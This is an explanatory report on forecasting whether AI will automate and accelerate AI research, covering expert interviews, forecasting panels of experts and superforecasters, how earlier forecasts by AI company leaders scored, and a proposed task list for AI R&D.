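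Participants offered three explanations for the divide between companies and universities: people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, employees see their company's models exceed expectations year after year, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate to impress investors. Academics described a culture that values criticism, and one PhD student thought that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot.

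Company researchers' predictions deserve extra weight if they are more confident because they have seen more, but not if the cause is recruitment or money. All three explanations would produce the same pattern of answers, so the interviews cannot show which is right. Former employees are of interest because they saw the progress from inside and no longer depend on the company for a salary. Field's study included four, and their views were mixed.

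### Why new evidence may not settle it

The experts at CSET's July 2025 workshop were split in a similar way. The meeting lasted a day and a half behind closed doors, with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, recall that people repeatedly talked past one another because they pictured the process of automation differently. They describe four such pictures:

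- AI does a growing share of the research and multiplies its output by 10, then 100, then 1,000. Bottlenecks appear, but faster progress soon removes them.
- AI does a growing share of the research, but each round of work yields too little to drive the next one, and capabilities level off early.
- AI automates some activities, such as coding, but not others, such as devising entirely new research programs, and the remaining human work sets the overall pace.
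- Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so people remain central.

All four begin with AI doing a growing share of the research, so the early data fit any of them. Later data may not help much either, because each side can explain away results that seem to contradict it. When the workshop took place, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A person who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while one who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would catch up quickly once the tools improved. Rapid automation of coding is also ambiguous. It may be a step toward automating everything else, or it may mean only that AI has finished the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

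Toner and colleagues still want more evidence, some of which could help distinguish between these pictures. For example, if researchers keep moving into new kinds of work as AI takes over their old tasks, that would support the last picture. They also suggest tracking how quickly AI advances from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and finally to setting research strategy, but data about strategy may not appear until shortly before full automation. They rate researchers' own impressions as one of the few indicators that are both easy to collect and especially valuable, though they warn that these impressions sometimes mislead.

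### Which obstacles have shrunk since 2024

Several of the limitations that Owen's participants described have weakened considerably. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, a successor could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. The models succeed at tasks of these lengths half the time, so the figures show progress on long tasks more than on reliability.

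On reliability, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude also writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck at the company. The effort of checking AI's work, which worried four of Owen's eight participants, therefore remains an obstacle even though the work has improved a lot.

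Open-ended planning has improved too. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Forethought's interviewees saw this risk in small experiments.

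The evidence on research taste is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice and asked Claude what it would have done next. A judge that knew how the session turned out preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic still considers people better at choosing problems and recognizing dead ends.

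Some of the milestones that Field's interviewees suggested as signs of approaching automation have also passed since 2025, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees in autumn 2026 and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

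## Forecasting panels of experts and superforecasters

Most of Owen's interviewees thought that AI with certain abilities would "significantly" accelerate research. Each could have meant something different by that word, and it is hard to imagine an event that would prove any of them wrong. A forecasting panel reduces this problem by having everyone estimate the probability of the same defined event and explain their estimates in writing. The Forecasting Research Institute, which specializes in such panels, also recruits superforecasters, who may know little about AI but have a record of accurate predictions.

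### A threefold acceleration before 2029

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study, run with the institute, on what might follow if AI automated AI research. The eight experts were invited for their technical research in AI or their experience forecasting its progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, another a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had done research in machine learning. All eight had some experience forecasting AI trends, which makes them unusual among AI researchers. The other ten participants were superforecasters, a label people earn by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

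The main question concerned effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used to train a model with the quality of the algorithms. To compare an older model with a better, newer one, METR asks how many times the older model's computing power developers would have needed to match the newer model using the algorithms of the older model's time, if they had about three months to adapt to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice as much computing power and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold. In the growth models' terms, effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Ajeya Cotra used the concept in a 2020 forecast of human-level AI, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes later models of automated AI research that build on it.

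The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. This would require the growth rate to triple, which is demanding because growth compounds. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

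These probabilities depend heavily on the deadline. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. If the pace tripled only at the start of 2028, the two years to the end of 2028 would contain four years' worth of growth at the old rate, and the event would not have happened. Someone could give a very low probability and still expect a dramatic acceleration before the end of the decade. The event would also count whatever its cause, so companies could in principle reach the threshold by buying far more chips, although both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power unlikely. They considered a rapid acceleration most likely in post-training, the improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, such as teaching it to reason at length.

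### If AI could do a month of research

METR also used conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Conditional forecasts can help identify the source of a disagreement. If two people give different probabilities for an acceleration but the same probability once they assume that AI can do a certain kind of research, they probably disagree about when AI will be able to do that research.

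In the pilot, for example, participants had to suppose that evaluations showed AI doing better than human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' median barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups on this question. The experts' median may have barely moved because they already expected AI to have this ability by then, or because they thought it would not speed up research much. The small sample could also explain it, since the median participant may change from one question to the next.

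Neither the experts nor the superforecasters thought they would learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected this by 2027. One participant cited Owen's interviews to argue that the benchmark misses novelty and open-ended planning. The pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more skeptical even under that condition, so they apparently doubted that automation would lead to so large an acceleration.

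The two groups disagreed most about the consequences for society. They gave probabilities for four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so the gap between them remained large.

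The written reasons suggest that some of this gap arose because the two groups imagined partly different scenarios when answering the same conditional question. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy consumption massively. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether the acceleration implied AGI, and they expected physical and technical barriers and human intervention to prevent the most extreme outcomes.

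### A quantity that someone can check

Unless people can later agree on whether a forecast came true, forecasters cannot learn from their mistakes and nobody can tell which of them to trust. Even then, a single outcome is not enough to judge a forecaster. A threefold acceleration before 2029, for example, would not show that the median expert was wrong to give it a 20% probability. It takes many questions with known outcomes to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time from one who is slightly overconfident.

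Effective compute is only partly suited to this purpose, since no single benchmark can compare an early model with a far more capable one. Researchers have often compared models by how well they predict text, but that measure doesn't capture the gains from teaching models to reason. METR therefore based the comparison on the judgment of a hypothetical panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other evidence to estimate the models' relative economic value. Real experts might well disagree about these estimates, and the participants' written reasons suggest that some of them understood the definition differently.

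More direct measures of automated research would have to come from AI companies, and Toner and colleagues call the companies' voluntary releases patchy. A forecasting question about such measures might therefore never have an agreed answer. The alternative is to ask about publicly available statistics that should change if AI research speeds up.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has taken that approach in a monthly survey that it began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as people policymakers would be inclined to consult. The experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. For many questions, participants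 give a central forecast, a value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a value they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

Wave 4 ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, and was about AI research and development. The Forecasting Research Institute designed it to gather forecasts about the feedback loop behind a possible intelligence explosion. The questions covered programming ability, hiring, company valuations and data center construction.

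| Quantity | Earlier figure | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with at most a year's experience, 2040 | 7% | 7.8% | 10% |
| Capacity of the world's largest class of data centers, end of 2030 | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts |
| Year by which there is an even chance that three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion | – | 2032 | 2033 |

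The two groups differed little on these questions, and their forecasts for data centers were statistically indistinguishable. But forecasters gave different reasons for similar numbers. Some attributed high valuations and the rapid construction of data centers to a bubble. Others expected better AI agents to let companies increase revenue dramatically without hiring more people, which would help explain why the median expert expected top AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. These figures are easy to check but only loosely connected to the speed of research. Investors may pay for data centers that turn out to be useless, and a company may stop hiring beginners because the economy is weak.

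The programming question was closer to the subject. Participants predicted the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% predicted for 2030. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was still much too low, but the error looks larger because each extra problem solved adds almost seven percentage points. The top quarter of superforecasters had predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

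### What a median hides

The usual way to combine a panel's answers is to take the median. A few extreme answers hardly affect it, but it may describe an opinion that nobody holds. If four of METR's eight experts had said 5% and the other four 35%, the median would still have been 20%. Murphy and colleagues' experts were divided in a similar way. Their median chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of them put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

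The method of combining forecasts matters most for rare events. Suppose nine people give an event a 0.1% chance and a tenth gives it 50%. The median is 0.1%, but the average is 5.1%. Some forecasters instead average the logarithms of the odds, which gives about 0.2% here. None of these methods is correct in general, since the tenth person may be confused or may know something the others do not. METR warns that some of its own combined figures are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

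Reporting the whole distribution preserves some of the information that a summary figure loses. For questions that forecasters answered with ranges, Murphy and colleagues combine the forecasts into one "pooled distribution", which lets them separate each forecaster's stated uncertainty from the disagreement between forecasters. Among experts, disagreement accounts for 51% of the total variation, so someone who relied on a single typical expert's range would miss about half of it.

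Averages can also mislead when readers misunderstand what the panel was estimating. Murphy and colleagues described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each fitted best. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues originally presented this as the probability of that scenario, but a person could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed out the error, the Forecasting Research Institute revised the paper and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

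Panelists may also revise their answers before anyone combines them. In the Delphi method, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews, people answer anonymously, receive feedback on the group's answers, and answer again. This can bring their answers closer together. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants' estimates of biological risk converged noticeably after they saw one another's forecasts and the results of a trial in which novices used AI for laboratory work. Because they saw both, it is unclear how much of the convergence came from seeing the forecasts.

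Forecasts can converge without becoming more accurate. The institute also ran a four-month tournament in 2022. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. On a question about computing power for AI in 2030, the experts' initial forecasts were far higher than the superforecasters', and the experts lowered them after discussion. Those initial forecasts already look too low, so lowering them seems to have made them less accurate.

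Adding more forecasters does not always help. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs. The combined forecast of the ten best programs roughly matched that of ten professionals, but the combined forecast of all 274 programs did much worse. A human panel could apply this lesson by giving more weight to members who have been accurate before, once enough questions have been settled.

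### Nine months later

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether they have changed their minds, while the AI Impacts surveys could compare only different samples. In April and May 2026, panelists again predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the predictions of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all participants, 15% raised their predictions by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

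The same wave of the survey included a question about the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete. The longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that forecasters expected by the end of the year had already happened.

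Forecasts of AGI remained much more distant. AGI was defined as AI that outperforms at least 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and gave 2050 as the median date if that happened. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, a person who held both views would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. The experts' other percentiles suggest that the probability would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

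The wording of one question also excluded a closely related event. In the next wave, the median expert and superforecaster gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, so a forecaster who correctly expected governments to intervene soon would have received no credit.

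Wave 10, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, returned to the consequences of faster AI progress. In its rapid-progress scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicts that advanced economies would grow 5% in 2050 under this scenario, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. The panelists evidently consider explosive economic growth unlikely even if AI becomes that capable. The difference between the 5% forecast and recent growth is not purely an estimate of AI's effect, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways, such as having more investment.

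The deadline for METR's original question has not passed, but METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives an early indication of how much faster research has become.

### Experts or trained forecasters?

Experts can judge what a benchmark result means and which obstacles AI developers might get around. Superforecasters have shown that they can turn incomplete evidence into accurate probabilities, and they have stayed accurate from one year to the next. But they earned their track records on geopolitical questions. They often start from how frequently similar events have happened, and no earlier technology has automated its own development. The historical record gives good reason to doubt that world energy consumption will double in a year, but it gives much less guidance on what would happen after AI replaced human researchers.

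The choice of experts can also affect the result. People who spend their time forecasting AI may do so because they already expect it to transform the world, which could explain part of the gap in METR's pilot. Agreement was closer in the larger panel, where Murphy and colleagues report that superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts, and that computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists rarely differed significantly. This contrasts with the divide between companies and universities in Field's interviews, though the panel's "industry" category includes many people who do not work at the leading AI companies.

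By spring 2026, superforecasters had come to expect some capabilities sooner than experts did. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, two years before the experts', and their date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier. They may have responded better to new evidence or overreacted to it. The rapid rise in METR's time horizon favors their earlier date for software tasks, but it does not show that they understand automated research better. An expert's account of the bottlenecks is still useful for understanding that research, even if a superforecaster is better at assigning the final probability.

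AI systems now compete with both groups. In Wilson's contest, the professionals' lead over the best programs was too small to distinguish from chance. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models, which it introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Alexander reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but counts conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Predicting what automated research would lead to requires conditional forecasts.

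## How earlier forecasts by insiders turned out

Most of the forecasts described so far are about future years, but some older ones can now be checked. The forecasters had very different access to information. Executives of AI companies see unreleased models and budgets, while independent experts know the field but depend largely on what the companies publish. Respondents to one of the best-scored surveys were mostly early in their AI careers.

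### A survey about the end of 2025

AI Digest, a project that tracks AI progress, worked with the AI Futures Project on a survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It drew 421 respondents between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*), and Epoch AI later analyzed the results. 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. The group was unusually bullish, with half expecting high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years before the combined date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

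| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value when respondents answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
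| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The AI Futures Project's summary, "about right on benchmarks", is fair for the five tests together, though the forecasts were too high on some tests and too low on others. On Cybench, the median respondent expected a gain of 27 percentage points, but the actual gain was 47. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish a high score on a hacking test. FrontierMath became easier to forecast while the survey was open, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%.

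Revenue was the largest miss. The survey form gave respondents an outdated starting figure; the three companies' annualized revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. If the median respondent had applied the same growth factor to the correct figure, the forecast would have been about $22 billion, so the outdated number explains less than half of the error. The rest came from respondents not expecting revenue to grow almost fivefold in a year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, reports in Planned Obsolescence having predicted somewhat too much progress on benchmarks and much too little revenue.

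Respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk rating in each of four areas. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. It removed the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody could score that forecast.

### Experts and superforecasters three years on

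Forecasts made further ahead did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
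| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because the experts did worse on other topics. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts were also further off on the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air. These results could reflect a general tendency among experts to expect rapid progress in their own technology, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for climate technology, but four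 AI outcomes and two climate outcomes are too few to establish that.

Individual participants of either kind failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

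### Dates that company leaders gave

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it. Fore (2025) reported that week, in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, that technology leaders disagreed about the timing.

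The first part should have come true by September 2025. As a claim about all software, it was far off. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A more charitable reading limits the claim to Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated in October 2025 that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, and 90% on a minority of teams. Amodei had said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "on many teams".

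Redwood Research expected the 90% mark to arrive 9 to 15 months after the prediction. Anthropic reported a figure of over 80% for May 2026, which was month 14, and considers it conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work. Its leaders' estimate of 90% or more also counts scripts and experimental code. So Amodei had the direction right but was wrong about the date by at least several months. Anyone who had expected the share to stay at its early 2025 level would have been much further off. The second part of the prediction is almost impossible to score, because "may" is compatible with any outcome.

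OpenAI's best-known forecast was that it would have intern-level AI for research by September 2026. Sam Altman called this "plausible" in October 2025, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, while The Information described the date as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI itself announced on September 6, 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

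OpenAI set this target, defined it, measured it and announced the result. Its data show that agents' success rate on researchers' tasks rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That doesn't refute the claim, since human interns need guidance too, but a skeptic and a believer could score the forecast differently from the same logs. A company can also work toward its own goal, so meeting the date is as much evidence of good planning as of foresight. OpenAI's target date for a more capable automated AI researcher is March 2028.

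At least one executive's forecast was too low. VentureBeat quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had tried to plan for tenfold growth a year but "saw 80x" in early 2026, which left it short of computing power. The 80x is an annualized rate for a single quarter, in which the business roughly tripled. The plan had allowed for growth of about 80% in that quarter. Looking back over three years in an interview with Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but he was less sure that he had foreseen the specific direction of code. Recollections like this are weaker evidence than predictions recorded in advance.

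### Milestones from the 2025 interviews

The people whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 mostly named signs to watch for, without dates. One researcher at a leading company implied a date for reaching a 40-hour time horizon. This person assumed that METR's time horizon at 50% success would keep doubling every four months, and said, "Maybe we need another five doublings." Five doublings take 20 months, which puts 40 hours in spring 2027 and 10 hours around September 2026. A Claude model reached 12 hours about half a year before that, so progress has been faster than forecast. METR rated a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks, so AI could pass 40 hours without anyone being able to confirm it.

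In August 2026, Field counted top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as one of the milestones that had been passed. AI systems achieved this in July 2025, before the interviews took place, so it should not count as a successful prediction. A better candidate for a successful prediction involves a setup by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, in which an AI agent repeatedly changes code, trains a model, and keeps or discards the change. One interviewee had said that an AI system training a seven-billion-parameter model on its own, even unreliably, would be a meaningful sign. Whether Karpathy's agent qualifies depends on how strictly one applies the model size.

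Other milestones lack a clear threshold. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that within one or two years AI would find ways to make pretraining, the main training run of a language model, more efficient "by significant margins". That period ends in September 2027, but nobody said how large a margin would count as significant. Half of the 20 interviewees who addressed the question clearly expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use. The study's definition of such models included any AI that contributes meaningfully to developing the most advanced models. By that definition the prediction has already failed, because Anthropic sells the coding assistant that its own staff use. If the prediction covers only the strongest models, it is still unresolved.

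### Where the errors come from

Vague wording is the best-documented source of error. The same forecast about code was off by 60 percentage points, by 40, or by almost nothing, depending on whose code one counts and how. Vagueness lets forecasters choose the most favorable reading afterward, though it doesn't by itself make a forecast too optimistic.

There is also good evidence that forecasters extend recent trends, which helps as often as it hurts. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that simply extended recent trends beat most people. The respondents who underestimated Cybench scores would also have done better to follow that rule. But the rule fails when the trend changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Someone who extended the earlier line from that point would have predicted only about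 half of the progress that followed. A forecast that AI research will speed up is a forecast of another such change, so a good record in steady periods is little evidence of whether such a forecast is right.

Private information should make insiders more accurate, and the 2025 survey contains an indirect test. Respondents who answered after the o3 announcement had information that OpenAI's staff presumably had earlier. The AI Futures Project reports that its employee Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 overall and 8th among the 138 people who had answered before the announcement. The top 41 therefore included 8 of the 138 early respondents and 33 of the 275 later ones, so later respondents were about twice as likely to place that high. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a few weeks' advance knowledge of one model was a considerable advantage. Nobody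 has published a comparable test for company employees.

Field's interviewees said that believers tend to join AI companies, but it is only a suspicion that this selection affects the accuracy of insiders' forecasts. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest, but over one year the two groups scored about equally well.

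Insiders have commercial incentives, but no one has shown how much these change their predictions. Redwood Research points out that Amodei had reasons both to suggest rapid progress and to present the earlier prediction as correct. The loose statements did err in that direction, though honest imprecision could also have produced them. A bold public prediction may attract investors at little risk, but a company that orders too many chips has to pay for them, which may be why Anthropic's plans for growth were too cautious. Universities may discourage bold predictions. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that academics avoid talking about AGI for fear of losing funding.

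### Giving better forecasters more weight

A panel could give more weight to new forecasts from people who have been more accurate in the past, but counting correct predictions is a poor way to identify them. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, grades 33 of its own 69 past predictions as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Whether 48% is a good hit rate depends on how bold the predictions were, and there is no way to tell that without stated probabilities.

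A better method is to adjust each forecaster's weight according to the probability they gave to what happened. If one person gave it 40% and another gave it 10%, the first person's weight rises fourfold relative to the second's. Redwood Research scores its disagreement with Amodei this way. It reads his "three to six months" as a 65% chance by month six, which leaves 35% for what happened, and estimates that its own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit", or slightly more than a factor of two.

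For example, multiplying the experts' probabilities for the tournament's four AI outcomes (0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086) gives about 0.0020, and multiplying the superforecasters' gives about 0.000031. The experts' product is 65 times as large, so if the two groups started with equal weight, the experts would end up with 98.5% and the superforecasters with 1.5%. The tournament also included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, to which the experts gave 9% and the superforecasters 1%. The combined forecast is 5% with equal weights and 8.9% with the new weights.

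That calculation treats the four outcomes as independent, but all four came from the same surprise, that language models improved much faster than people expected. Someone who foresaw it would have done well on every question. If the four together are only as informative as one typical question among them, the experts' advantage shrinks from 65 to about 2.8, their weight to 74%, and the combined forecast to 6.9%. If the groups are scored on all 38 questions, where they roughly tied, the forecast returns to about 5%. The choice of which questions are relevant therefore affects the result as much as the forecasters' records do.

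It is hard to tell which forecaster is better from a small number of questions, even when the outcomes are independent. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 50%. On average, it takes about 36 independent questions for the results to favor the better forecaster by 20 to 1. The 2025 survey had 11 questions, one of which became void, and Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks tend to move together.

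Forecasters who are accurate on short-term questions may also not be accurate on the long-term ones that matter here. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. The 2025 respondents were about right on benchmarks, but the AI Futures Project remarks that it would be naive to conclude from this that AI is on track for their median date of 2030. Respondents with later dates did just as well. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, and the economist Ege Erdil disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, in part because they disagree about what benchmark scores mean. Two people who disagree in this way could make identical forecasts of next year's scores, and scoring those forecasts would then give no reason to trust one person over the other.

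A question can show which forecasters are more accurate only if they answer it differently. Redwood Research would like companies to predict which software engineering tasks AI will do on its own 3 to 12 months ahead and how much it will speed up their engineers, with clear criteria for judging the predictions.

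## Task lists, time use and the limit set by what is not automated

A forecaster who knows how AI affects particular tasks can try to estimate its effect on research as a whole, using a method from labor economics. The forecaster lists the tasks that make up a job, finds out how much time each takes, estimates how much faster AI makes each one, and adds up the time the tasks would then take. For example, a researcher might spend 20 hours a week writing code, 10 planning experiments and 10 in meetings. If AI makes coding four times as fast and changes nothing else, the same work takes 25 hours instead of 40, so the researcher is 1.6 times as fast.

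Adding up the time spent on tasks that could be automated is easy, but there is little data on how AI researchers spend their time, and they change what they work on once part of the work takes little effort.

### A list of tasks for AI research

Economists usually take their tasks from O*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations. In Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho explain that O*NET is too coarse for AI research. Its closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks, the first of which is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Almost everything an AI engineer does fits that description, so it can't be used to track which parts of the job AI has taken over.

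Denain, Kwon and Ho drew on the literature and their own brainstorming to make a replacement list of over sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's _O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) names the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping finished models available to users, each of which includes several tasks. The researchers split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. They split tasks that require research taste especially finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree most about those tasks.

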